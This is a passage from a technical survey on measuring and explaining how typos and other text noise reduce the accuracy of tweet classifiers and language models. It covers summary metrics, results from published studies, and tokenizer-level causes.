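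Suppose classifier A always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95, while B gives its own 0.80. At strength 0.10, both are right 78% of the time. A's Brier score is 0.78 × 0.05² + 0.22 × 0.95² = 0.20, and B's is better, at 0.17. At strength 0.30, A is still right 56% of the time, but its Brier score is 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving both labels a probability of 0.50. Anyone deciding which tweets to send to a moderator would then do better without A's probabilities.

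Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to build their stability measure from probabilities, because networks differ in how closely their probabilities match their accuracy. That choice makes sense for studying labels alone. If the application uses the probabilities, the measure should include overconfidence, because it is then a real fault. Such a measure requires the full set of probabilities, but many commercial language models return only text or a few of the most likely tokens.

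### Fitting an exponential curve

Another way to summarise a curve is to fit a formula to it and report the formula's parameters. Tao and colleagues use

$$\frac{q(\varepsilon)}{q(0)} = A\,e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A)$$

where *q* is a performance score and *A* is a fitted amplitude, unrelated to classifier A. The amplitude is the share of the clean score that noise can destroy, and 1 − *A* is the share that remains however strong the noise gets. The decay rate *k* sets how quickly the vulnerable share disappears. Half of it has gone at a strength of 0.69/*k*, so *k* = 7 means half is gone when noise affects 10% of the units.

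An exponential is the natural shape if each error has the same chance of destroying the remaining information. Tao and colleagues tested this with a more flexible formula that replaces *kε* with (*kε*)<sup>β</sup>. For character noise, β was 0.96, close enough to 1 to use the ordinary exponential. For deleted words, it was 1.18. An exponent above 1 means the curve starts flat and then steepens, which contradicts their explanation that the first few deleted words do disproportionate damage.

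For a balanced two-class task, it makes sense to set the plateau at chance instead of fitting it. The formula then reduces to a retained skill of $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. Matching classifier A's retained skill exactly requires *k* = 3.3 at strength 0.05 but 6.3 at 0.30. For B, the values are 1.8 and 2.5. Both curves fall too steadily to be exponential, so a single *k* would depend on which strengths the tester included.

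Even with a good fit, *k* can be misleading if the amplitude is free to vary. At low strengths the formula is roughly 1 − *Akε*, so the data determine only the product of the amplitude and the decay rate. An amplitude of 1 with *k* = 2 and an amplitude of 0.5 with *k* = 4 give retained scores of 0.82 and 0.84 at strength 0.10. Few tests could distinguish these scores, though one decay rate is twice the other. The curves separate clearly only at high strengths, reaching 0.37 and 0.57 at 0.50, where a tweet may be unreadable.

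Tao and colleagues recognise this trade-off and compare *k* directly only for models whose amplitudes are all about 1. For other models, they first rescale each curve by its plateau height. A tweet curve has six strengths, so a tester should fix the amplitude or report it beside *k*.

### Levene and Harris's robustness index

Levene and Harris propose a more elaborate method that starts with an upper limit on error and produces a single ranking. They add Gaussian noise, which is random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to numerical inputs and leave categories, such as a patient's sex, unchanged. They scale the noise to each input's spread, so σ = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the input.

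Let *E*(σ) be the network's error after one random draw of noise over the whole data set. For classification the error is the Brier score, and for predicting a quantity it is the mean squared error. A network is "θ-robust" at significance level α if θ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$P\big(E(\sigma)\le\theta\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.05, the error stays at or below θ in at least 95% of random draws of noise with strength σ. A smaller θ means a more robust network. Monte Carlo simulation estimates θ by adding fresh noise to the data, measuring the error, repeating this many times, and taking the level that 95% of the errors do not exceed. This method needs only the network's outputs, so it would work for any classifier that returns probabilities.

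Levene and Harris do this in steps of 0.01 from σ = 0 to σ = 1. They divide each θ by the error on unperturbed data, so a value of 2 means the limit is twice the baseline error. Unlike an accuracy curve, this curve rises as performance gets worse.

To each one they fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

$$f(\sigma)=d+(a-d)\exp\!\big(-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}\big)$$

The parameters *d* and *a* are the lower and upper levels, *b* controls the steepness, and *c* is the inflection point, where the curve rises fastest. At that point it has completed about 37% of its rise. The "knee" is the point of greatest curvature before the inflection, and Levene and Harris treat it as the end of the early stretch in which error grows slowly. They suggest setting a practical limit on noise at either the knee or the point where error has doubled.

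The knee isn't always a usable limit. For the cancer-deaths data described below, the error at the knee is 17.6 times the baseline. Levene and Harris therefore prefer the doubling point for predicting quantities and recommend the knee for classification. But for breast-cancer diagnosis, a classification task, the knee is at σ = 0 when noise affects every input, which would mean the network can tolerate no noise.

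The robustness index compares fitted curves after removing their heights. It replaces *f* with (*f* − *d*)/(*a* − *d*), so that every curve rises from 0 towards 1. For two data sets *i* and *j*, the rescaled curves cross at

$$\sigma^* = \frac{b_i c_i-b_j c_j}{b_i-b_j}$$

From this, Levene and Harris calculate the share of the range from 0 to 1 over which curve *i* lies below curve *j*. A data set's index is the average of these shares over all the data sets it is compared with, and a higher index is supposed to mean greater robustness.

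They tested five data sets: US cancer death rates by year, flu vaccination rates in 31 countries, heart-disease diagnosis, breast-cancer diagnosis, and images of handwritten digits. Their own figures show a problem with the index. The last column below comes from putting σ = 1 into their fitted curves.

| Data set | Index | Rank | σ at which error doubles | Error at σ = 1, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
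| Cancer deaths | 0.99 | 1 | 0.055 | 94 times |
| Flu vaccination | 0.66 | 2 | 0.073 | 52 times |
| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 3 | 0.303 | 5.2 times |
| Heart disease | 0.28 | 4 | Not reached | 1.9 times |
| Handwritten digits | 0.17 | 5 | 0.153 | 29 times |

The cancer-deaths network ranks first even though its error doubles sooner than any other network's and ends up 94 times its initial size. The heart-disease network, whose error never doubles within the range, ranks only fourth.

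This happens because the index discards the height of each curve. At σ = 1, the cancer-deaths curve has completed 39% of its fitted rise and the heart-disease curve 78%, so cancer deaths score as more robust. But the first curve is rising towards 242 times the baseline and the second towards only 2.2 times. Levene and Harris remove the height deliberately, to compare shapes on a common scale, so the index measures how late the damage comes, not how large it is. The 242 is an extrapolation, since the curve reaches only 94 within the range they tested.

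The same thing would happen with classifiers A and B. If each loss is divided by that classifier's total loss at 0.30, A reaches 18%, 35% and 71% of its total loss at the three middle strengths, and B reaches 17%, 33% and 67%. The two curves look almost identical, although A loses 34 points in total and B loses 18.

Dividing by the baseline error also penalises networks that were accurate to begin with. The heart-disease network has a Brier score of 0.106 without noise, so even answering 50–50 every time would only multiply its error by 2.4. The breast-cancer network starts at 0.020 and rises by a factor of 5.2 to about 0.105, roughly the heart-disease network's score on clean data. Similarly, A and B both have a 22% error rate at strength 0.10, which is 2.2 times A's clean error but only 1.4 times B's.

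θ-robustness is the most useful part of the method for tweets, but it needs several changes. Each draw has to be a fresh copy of the whole test set with random typos, and the realised edit rate replaces σ. Five copies are too few to estimate a 95% limit. With 20, the tester can take the 19th-lowest error as a rough estimate, and 100 would be better.

The limit may be only slightly above the mean. In the earlier example of 2,000 tweets, random edits gave the accuracy of one copy a standard error of 0.45 points, so the 95% limit on the error rate would be about 0.7 points above the mean. The limit covers only the random edits, so the error rate on another sample of tweets could easily exceed it. It also provides no guarantee about any one tweet.

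The Gompertz fit is harder to justify for text. Levene and Harris estimated four parameters from 101 noise levels, while a tweet test may have only six noise levels. The noise scale for tweets also often ends before the error levels off, so the upper level *a* would again be an extrapolation. With so few points, it is better to join them with straight lines and report the doubling point directly.

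### What to report together

No single number is enough when curves cross, but a short set can cover most purposes:

- clean accuracy, the chance level, and accuracy at two or three realised strengths chosen before the test;
- the absolute drop at those strengths, with its paired interval, and the numbers of tweets that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right;
- mean accuracy over a stated range, with the unit of strength and the upper limit;
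- the strength at which accuracy reaches the lowest level acceptable for the job;
- the Brier score at the same strengths, if anyone will use the probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues follow the most important part of this advice by printing the relative drop in brackets beside each score under typos. Readers can calculate retained accuracy and retained skill from the first item, so a paper needs to report them separately only if it compares tasks. The flip rate is worth printing when there are more than two labels, because counts of right and wrong answers don't show changes from one wrong label to another.

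The tester should also publish the accuracy at every strength, even if only in an appendix. Readers can then calculate a different summary, and they can see that A is the better choice when less than 10% of words are changed and B is better above that.

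## What published tests have found

The published tests on tweets cover only parts of a robustness curve. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* comes closest to the test described so far, with each kind of edit tested at three strengths. Most of the other tweet studies in this section use deliberately chosen edits or none, so the evidence on random errors comes mainly from tests on film reviews, exam questions and voice commands.

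### Tests on tweets

The largest losses are in stance detection. Dogan and colleagues looked for ways Twitter users could hide their opinions from classifiers. They fine-tuned two models, BERT-large and Twitter-RoBERTa (a RoBERTa model also trained on 58 million tweets), on tweets about five topics, including atheism and abortion. A program then edited one to four words in each of 1,249 test tweets. With four words edited, look-alike characters (as in "humän") cut BERT's macro-F1 by 28%, a space inside each edited word cut it by 27%, and shuffled middle letters cut it by 23%. Stance tweets average about 21 words and symbols, so four words is roughly a fifth of a tweet.

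These figures probably overstate the effect of random errors, because the program first edited the words in each tweet that were closest in meaning to the topic. In a tweet about abortion, it would edit "abortion" before "the". Random errors would often fall on words that have no bearing on stance. The program didn't use the classifier to choose words, so its edits were milder than those an adversarial search would make.

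Some of the loss may also come from edits that made tweets unreadable. Two of the researchers read five tweets for each kind of edit at each strength. Shuffling made two of the five unreadable both when it affected two words and when it affected four. Two out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, so this check can't show how much of the 23% loss came from the classifier mislabeling tweets that people could still read.

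In another experiment, Dogan and colleagues chose the words to edit at random. The programs they tested used people's tweets, and the other Twitter users they mentioned, to guess where they lived. One program's guesses got farther from the true location as the number of edited words per tweet rose. Another program's guesses hardly changed because it depended mainly on the mentions, which were not edited. A classifier that receives only the text can't compensate for edited words in this way.

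A sentiment classifier can keep most of its accuracy when many words are removed, if they are mostly stop words. Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, fine-tuned BERT on TweetEval's sentiment tweets and tested it on cleaned versions of the test tweets. Removing punctuation, capitals and stray single letters lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 67.1%. Removing stop words as well took out about 39% of the tokens in the test set and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 64.3%. Both starting scores come from the same condition, so the difference between them gives a rough idea of the chance variation. That difference reached 0.8 points for the older types of neural network in the study, which makes the loss from removing punctuation, capitals and single letters look small.

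Deleting a random 39% of the tokens would probably lower accuracy by much more than 3.8 points, because stop words carry little sentiment. Other tasks depend on them. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for, removing stop words cut BERT's accuracy from 96.9% to 48.8%. Lists of stop words usually include "who", "where" and "how", which are the best clues to the type of answer. Adding words did not lower BERT's accuracy on tweets. When Miyajiwala and colleagues trained it on cleaned tweets and tested it on raw ones, accuracy rose by less than half a point.

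Neither of these studies used ordinary typos in the text of tweets. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined typos already present in tweets. Six large language models sorted 15,160 tweets about 19 disasters into categories such as injured people and urgent needs. For GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct label change with the number of typos, hashtags, emoji and other features in a tweet.

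The estimated effect of a typo is small and uncertain. At GPT-4o's average accuracy of 80%, one more typo lowers the chance of a correct label by about 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.0 to a gain of 0.1. For Mistral, whose average accuracy is 70%, the estimate is a loss of 1.0 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 0.2. Neither result is significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.077 and 0.113), although the abstract lists typos among the models' vulnerabilities. Tweets with typos may also differ from other tweets in ways that the regression omits, such as how hurried the writer was. Adding typos at random avoids that problem because each tweet is compared with an altered copy of itself.

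The last tweet test varies the severity of its edits, but they have little to do with misspelling. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested ways of detecting bots among 2,432 Twitter accounts. One classifier used 12 simple features of an account's profile text and one sample tweet, such as their length and the number of links. Katyal rewrote a growing share of the bots' tweets to resemble human ones, removing surplus links, hashtags and mentions and toning down capitals and exclamation marks. Katyal measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher "bot" score than a randomly chosen human, which is 0.5 for guessing.

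| Share of bot tweets rewritten | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured AUC | 0.842 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.785 |
| Straight line between the ends | 0.842 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.785 |

Because the strength is a share of tweets, the expected curve is a straight line, and the three points between the ends add little information. The edits also deliberately remove what the classifier counts, whereas a random typo inside a word would change almost none of the 12 features. This classifier might therefore lose little accuracy from errors that would seriously reduce BERT's.

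### Whether pretraining on tweets helps

In an automatic test, Dogan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the relative accuracy losses of Twitter-RoBERTa and BERT. They had expected Twitter-RoBERTa to cope better with new misspellings because it had processed millions of misspelled tweets in pretraining. On 82 tweets that they edited by hand, Twitter-RoBERTa lost only about half as much accuracy as BERT.

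| Edit | BERT, automatic | Twitter-RoBERTa, automatic | BERT, by hand | Twitter-RoBERTa, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 28% of F1 | 20% of F1 | 31 points | 16 points |
| Spaces inside words | 27% of F1 | 25% of F1 | 30 points | 16 points |
| Shuffled letters | 23% of F1 | 20% of F1 | 33 points | 16 points |

The figures for automatic editing are for four edited words. The figures for editing by hand are net losses of accuracy, meaning the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right.

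The manual test put BERT at a disadvantage. The researchers had developed their edits by trying to fool BERT, and the 82 tweets included some they had picked because BERT labelled them correctly. BERT therefore had more correct answers to lose, since its accuracy on the original tweets was 85%, against 79% for Twitter-RoBERTa. Three people applied the same type of edit to each tweet, so the 90 shuffled versions come from only 30 tweets. BERT did better on one edit, joining neighbouring words, which lowered its accuracy by 6 points and Twitter-RoBERTa's by 13.

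The automatic test covers many more tweets, and Twitter-RoBERTa lost slightly less on all three edits in the table. But the test sets had only 169 to 295 tweets per topic. The climate change set had only 11 tweets in the "against" class, which counts for a third of macro-F1, so a few changed labels could shift the score by several points. BERT still had the higher F1 after four edits.

Even a clear advantage for Twitter-RoBERTa over BERT-large would not prove that training on tweets caused it. BERT-large has nearly three times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the two models differ in their original pretraining. In Tang and colleagues' test on film reviews, ordinary RoBERTa, which had no extra training on tweets, lost far less accuracy than BERT. A fair test would compare Twitter-RoBERTa with ordinary RoBERTa of the same size on the same perturbed tweets. Until someone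 makes that comparison, testers have no good reason to assume that pretraining on Twitter makes a model robust to typos.

### Film reviews

Film reviews have been tested at many more error rates. *Noisy Text Data*, the 2020 study of BERT, uses ten, from 0 to 22.5% of characters, and replaces each chosen character with one from a neighbouring key. It tests single-sentence reviews from SST-2 and full-length reviews from IMDB. This table shows seven of the ten rates, with the equivalent share of five-letter words that contain at least one error.

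| Characters replaced | 0 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 22.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-letter words hit | 0 | 12% | 23% | 41% | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| F1 on SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| F1 on IMDB | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

On SST-2, F1 falls fairly steadily, by a little under two points for each additional 1% of characters with errors. More than half of the range of error rates lies above 10% of characters, where the errors affect over 40% of the words and nobody checked whether people could still judge the reviews. F1 depends on how often a classifier predicts the positive class, so it can fall below 0.5 while accuracy stays at 50%. The lowest scores therefore don't mean that BERT did worse than guessing.

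Each point on this curve comes from a model trained on reviews with that point's level of noise. This training should have helped, so the IMDB results are puzzling. Tao and colleagues' small language model, trained on clean reviews, was still 71% accurate with 20% of characters replaced. BERT's F1 at the same noise level was 0.44, even though it had trained on noisy reviews and IMDB's long texts gave it many more words to use. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but that is a large gap to explain, so the SST-2 curve is safer to quote.

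Moradi and Samwald trained four models on clean data and compared them on five tasks. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, which learned to predict words in many different orders, and ELMo, an older model that builds its representation of a word from the letters. The table shows accuracy on film reviews. The typo column gives the average accuracy across five kinds of edit (insertion, deletion, neighbouring-key substitution, swap and repetition), with at most one edit in each review.

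| Model | Clean | One typo | Words reordered once |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.2% | 76.9% | 76.4% |
| RoBERTa | 94.0% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| XLNet | 93.1% | 77.6% | 83.8% |
| ELMo | 87.6% | 78.3% | 65.9% |

ELMo starts about five points behind the other three classifiers but is slightly ahead after one typo, so its curve crosses all of theirs. It falls behind RoBERTa as the number of edits grows. Averaged over all of Moradi and Samwald's character edits, which also include common misspellings and changes of case, ELMo is 76.4% accurate with at most one edit and 70.1% with up to four, while RoBERTa goes from 75.6% to 72.1%. Reordering the words lowers ELMo's accuracy by 22 points and XLNet's by only 9. A classifier can thus be the most robust of a group to one kind of error and the least robust to another, which is a good reason to plot character and word errors separately.

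The size of the loss from a single typo is harder to believe. These four tests all used BERT on film reviews, and the third column gives their strengths in the same unit, assuming 19 words per review sentence.

| Test | Strength as stated | Share of words with errors | BERT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One typo in a random word | 5% | 7 points |
| Moradi and Samwald | At most one typo | 5% | 15 points |
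| Tang and colleagues | 40% of words | 40% | 19 points |
| *Noisy Text Data*, SST-2 | 10% of characters | 41% | 19 points of F1 |

The last two tests agree well despite their different training data, but the first two don't. Sun and colleagues' program tried typos until one fooled the classifier, so it should have done more harm than Moradi and Samwald's random edits, but it did half as much. If accuracy fell at a steady rate to the 19-point loss at 40%, one typo would lower it by only two or three points. Moradi and Samwald used a larger version of BERT and other test sentences, but neither difference obviously explains a 15-point loss. Their finding that most of the damage comes from the first edit therefore needs confirmation, which a test on tweets at several low noise levels could provide.

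### Whether newer and larger models do better

Current language models have billions of parameters, while BERT and its relatives have hundreds of millions at most. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models with typos in 10%, 40% and 70% of the words. The tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics and translation, in up to 12 languages. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones usually lost a smaller share of their score when 10% of the words had typos.

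| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The trend disappears when the loss is measured in points. The large Gemma model lost almost the same number of points as the small one, but from a clean score of 61 rather than 24. Small models that already fail most questions have few points left to lose, so the loss in points understates the effect of errors on them. The relative loss has the opposite bias if the small models' few right answers were mostly easy ones. Retained skill would help settle this, but the averages combine tasks with different chance levels. It is fair to conclude that larger models keep a bigger proportion of a higher score, which is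 useful in practice but is weaker evidence that they handle typos better.

The task most like tweet classification was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, Qwen's scores hardly changed when 10% of words had typos, and OLMo lost fewer than 10 points even at 70%. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, tested in four languages, scored 55.8% with typos in 10% of words, 49.3% at 40% and 43.2% at 70%. Guessing gives 33%, so the model lost more than half of its margin over chance as the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%.

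Zhao and colleagues also found that training a language model to follow instructions raised its scores but often left the loss from typos as large or larger. Including worked examples in the prompt didn't reduce the loss either. The language of the text made more difference. With typos in 10% of the words, Qwen lost 5.6% of its score in English and 17.5% in Bengali, while Gemma gained 2.0% in English and lost 11.9% in Russian. A curve measured on English tweets may therefore underestimate the loss for tweets in other languages.

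Some of the best-known commercial models also lose accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered multiple-choice questions in six well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its word-level edits included typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and deleted stop words. For each model, it reports the loss from the most harmful of these edits, averaged over the six tests.

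| Model | Loss from the most harmful word-level edit |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 8.5 points |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.5 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 points |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points |

Within the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, models eight or nine times larger consistently lost less, but only by about two points. GPT-5 lost as much as the smallest Qwen model, although its low reasoning setting may have increased its loss. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the table does not cover the newest ones. Each figure is for the worst of several edits, so it overstates the harm typos do. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2%. When that model reasoned step by step before answering, its average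 loss from the three most harmful edits fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues checked more carefully than most that the altered questions still had the same answers. A language model judged 100 examples for every combination of test and edit. For the four riskiest edits, which included typos and deleted stop words, three experts also labelled 35 examples from each test. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information. In contrast, Moradi and Samwald's readers accepted only 39% of texts with deleted, replaced or reordered words or altered negations. The results differ mainly because Romanou and colleagues deleted only stop words. An exam question can also lose "the" or "of" and keep its answer, but a tweet that loses "not" may need the opposite label, so the 99.8% may not hold for the same edits on sentiment tweets.

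In the same study, a single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure includes changes to the prompt's layout, such as added quotation marks, which disturbed the rankings more than splitting words did. For split words and extra spaces around punctuation, the average rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9 when the prompt contained no examples (1 means the same order). With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.94 and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89, so most of these changes were minor. Some may also be due to chance, since models with nearly equal scores can swap places when only a few answers change.

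Models of the same size can differ far more in how much accuracy they lose to errors than small and large models do. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 500 commands to a voice assistant. Each model had to assign each command one of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm, without training on the task. The commands average about seven words, so they are shorter than most tweets. Among the 28 models with a clean accuracy above 30%, swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and by at most 6.4. Typos lowered it by between 1.3 and 25.9 points. Putting the commands in lower case changed no model's accuracy, as one would expect if they were already in lower case.

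| Model | Parameters | Loss from typos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 11.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 25.9 points |

The loss alone is a poor guide to which model is more accurate on tweets with typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points, falling from 62.4% to about 61%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost nine times as many points but ended at about 60%, because it started at 71.8%, the best clean accuracy of all the models. The comparison also rests on one random draw of errors. The 1.3-point loss was the smallest of 28 measured, so it is probably partly due to luck, and Ganesh and colleagues warn against treating it as a general guarantee.

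Flip rates show the same trend as the relative losses. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, an audit published in November 2026, reports that larger models changed fewer of their decisions under 20% typos.

Imran and colleagues' pair of regressions is the closest thing to a comparison by model size for tweets. The estimated loss per typo was almost the same for GPT-4o as for Mistral 7B, but both estimates were too uncertain to reveal a moderate difference. The main reason to choose a larger model to classify misspelled tweets is therefore its higher accuracy on clean tweets. Even that advantage is not certain, since a fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the crisis tweets, slightly above GPT-4o's best score of 0.76.

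### The results side by side

The table below gives one result from each study, with the unit in which it states the strength.

| Study | Text and model | Edit | Strength and its unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues | Stance tweets, BERT | Look-alike characters in topic words | 4 words per tweet | F1 down 28% |
| Miyajiwala and colleagues | Sentiment tweets, BERT | Punctuation and stop words removed | All such tokens, about 39% of the total | Accuracy 68.1% to 64.3% |
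| Imran and colleagues | Crisis tweets, GPT-4o | None added | Typos already in each tweet | About 0.9 points per typo, not significant |
| Katyal | Twitter accounts, random forest | Bot tweets rewritten to look human | 100% of bot tweets | AUC 0.842 to 0.785 |
| *Noisy Text Data* | SST-2 film reviews, BERT | Neighbouring keys, in training data too | 10% of characters | F1 0.89 to 0.70 |
| Moradi and Samwald | Film reviews, BERT | Five kinds of typo | At most 1 edit per text | Accuracy down 15 points |
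| Zhao and colleagues | Mixed tasks, Gemma 3 12B | Keyboard typos | 10% of words | Average score down 3.7% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Exam questions, Claude Opus 4.5 | Most harmful word-level edit | Default setting of each edit | Accuracy down 6.5 points |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Voice commands, 28 models | Typos | One setting for all models | Accuracy down 1.3 to 25.9 points |

The two rows that state a strength of 10% are not directly comparable, because one counts characters and the other counts words. BERT lost 19 points of F1 with errors in 10% of characters, while Gemma lost 3.7% of its score, or 2.3 points, in Zhao and colleagues' test. But 10% of characters means errors in about 41% of five-letter words, four times as many as in the Gemma test. At 2.5% of characters, which affects 12% of such words, BERT lost 3 points. The tasks are too different to call the two models equally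 robust, but most of the apparent progress between 2020 and 2025 comes from the change of unit.

Dogan and colleagues edited four words, which is about a fifth of a typical stance tweet but would be more than half of a seven-word voice command. Katyal gives the share of tweets rewritten, which can't be converted into a number of words or characters because some tweets need several changes to look human and others need none. Imran and colleagues give no perturbation strength, so their result can't be plotted on another study's curve.

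The results are also in different units. A 28% relative loss of F1 is larger than a 19-point loss only if the clean F1 was above 0.68, and a fall of 0.057 in AUC doesn't correspond to any fixed number of points of accuracy. Comparisons are sound only between models tested on the same altered texts in the same study, such as ELMo and RoBERTa or the three sizes of Qwen3.

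## Why accuracy falls

A random typo produces a wrong label only if the classifier fails to recognise the misspelled word and the rest of the tweet doesn't contain enough evidence for the correct label. Whether the classifier recognises the word depends mainly on how it processes text, and whether the remaining evidence is enough depends mainly on the tweet and the task.

### From a typo to a wrong label

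When a word is missing from BERT's vocabulary, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remaining letters until none are left. In a film review quoted in *Noisy Text Data*, one wrong key turns "nature" into "natuee". The tokenizer splits the misspelling into three pieces and uses "##" to mark each piece that continues a word.

| Version | Tokens |
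|---|---|
| Clean | about, human, nature |
| Typo | about, human, nat, ##ue, ##e |
| Word deleted | about, human |

Each vocabulary entry has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The typo replaces the vector for "nature" with three vectors that the model learned mostly from other words. The model's layers combine these with the vectors of the surrounding words, and the output layer turns the result into a score for each label. Deleting "nature" also removes its vector but adds no misleading ones.

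The predicted label changes only if the scores cross the decision boundary, where two labels are equally likely. For a two-label classifier that gives "positive" a probability *p*, a convenient score is

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The classifier labels a tweet positive when *z* is above 0 and negative when it is below. Suppose a typo in "beautiful" lowers *z* by 1.6. A tweet that starts at 2.0 (an 88% probability of being positive) falls to 0.4 (60%) and keeps its label. A tweet that starts at 0.9 (71%) falls to −0.7 (33%), so its label changes to negative.

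Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, followed single words through these steps. They took adjectives with a known positive or negative sentiment and made one typo in the middle of each. They also collected versions with repeated letters from 1.6 million tweets. For each misspelling, they measured how similar the model's vector was to that of the correct word, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. They then checked whether a fine-tuned classifier still gave the right sentiment, counting only words it had labelled correctly before the misspelling. These are the results for BERT:

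| Effect on the tokens | Example | Similarity | Sentiment still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single token replaced by other pieces | tasty → taaasty | 0.29 | 56% |
| Several pieces, none kept | stun → stunn | 0.41 | 65% |
| Some pieces kept | effectiveness → efectiveness | 0.58 | 80% |
| All pieces kept, others added | hilarious → hilariousss | 0.69 | 91% |

Guessing gives 50%, so BERT recovered almost nothing from a misspelled word whose correct spelling was a single token. The correct words had an average similarity of 0.69 to "the", an unrelated word, so the misspellings in the first three rows were less similar to the correct word than "the" was.

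Common words are usually single tokens, so typos do the most damage to words the model has learned well. The first row covers 36% of the typos but 70% of the repeated-letter spellings from tweets. Averaged over all the typos, BERT still classified the sentiment of about 70% of the words correctly, as expected if typos reduced its accuracy to chance on 60% of the words and did no harm to the rest. The test excluded words of four letters or fewer and presented each word alone, whereas in a tweet the surrounding words might help.

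### Typos compared with deleted words

In August 2026, Tao and colleagues compared character noise with word deletion in nine embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and 18 language models. The main test was how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. They fitted the exponential formula described earlier to each model's scores and found decay rates between 1.41 and 1.57 under word deletion and between 5.68 and 8.70 under random character substitution.

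For the language models, the measure was how much the noise changed next-token probabilities. In both groups, the models' curves were closer together under word deletion. The table shows this spread as the standard deviation across models divided by their mean.

| Models | Spread under word deletion | Spread under character substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Nine embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| 18 language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

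Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenizers. At the same percentage setting, character noise changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion did. That ratio exaggerates the effect of a single character edit because it compares a share of characters with a share of words. One character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7, so a typo changes roughly two or three times as many tokens as a deleted word. In the "natuee" example, one token was replaced and two were added.

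The decay rates also need to be converted from characters to words. Editing 10% of characters changes about 41% of five-letter words, and at that error rate the embedding models kept 51 to 63% of their clean score. At a decay rate of 1.5, deleting 41% of the words would leave 54%. Misspelling a word therefore did about as much harm as deleting it, and most of the apparent four- to sixfold difference in decay comes from measuring one error in characters and the other in words. This is consistent with the finding that, for the same number of changed tokens, deleting words moved the vector about three times as far as editing characters. A typo changes more tokens than a deletion but does less harm per token, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

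The study gives better evidence that tokenizers help explain why models differ under character noise. Among embedding models that shared a tokenizer, the spread between models fell from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. The researchers also grouped the edits into runs while keeping the share of edited characters fixed. Lengthening the runs from 1 character to 12 halved the change in the token sequence and reduced the spread from 14.3% to 5.6%. But longer runs also damage fewer words, so this experiment can't separate the tokenizer's effect from that of having more intact words.

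A model's training also affects its decay rate. Under word deletion, eight models, including BERT and RoBERTa, had decay rates from 2.1 to 9.7. After all eight were trained to give similar vectors to sentences with related meanings, their rates ranged from 1.41 to 1.57. Under character noise, the same training brought the rates closer together, but they still differed widely. These rates can't be used to predict a tweet classifier's accuracy, because fine-tuning a classifier is a different kind of training and none of the data came from Twitter. The few classification tests used news articles and film reviews.

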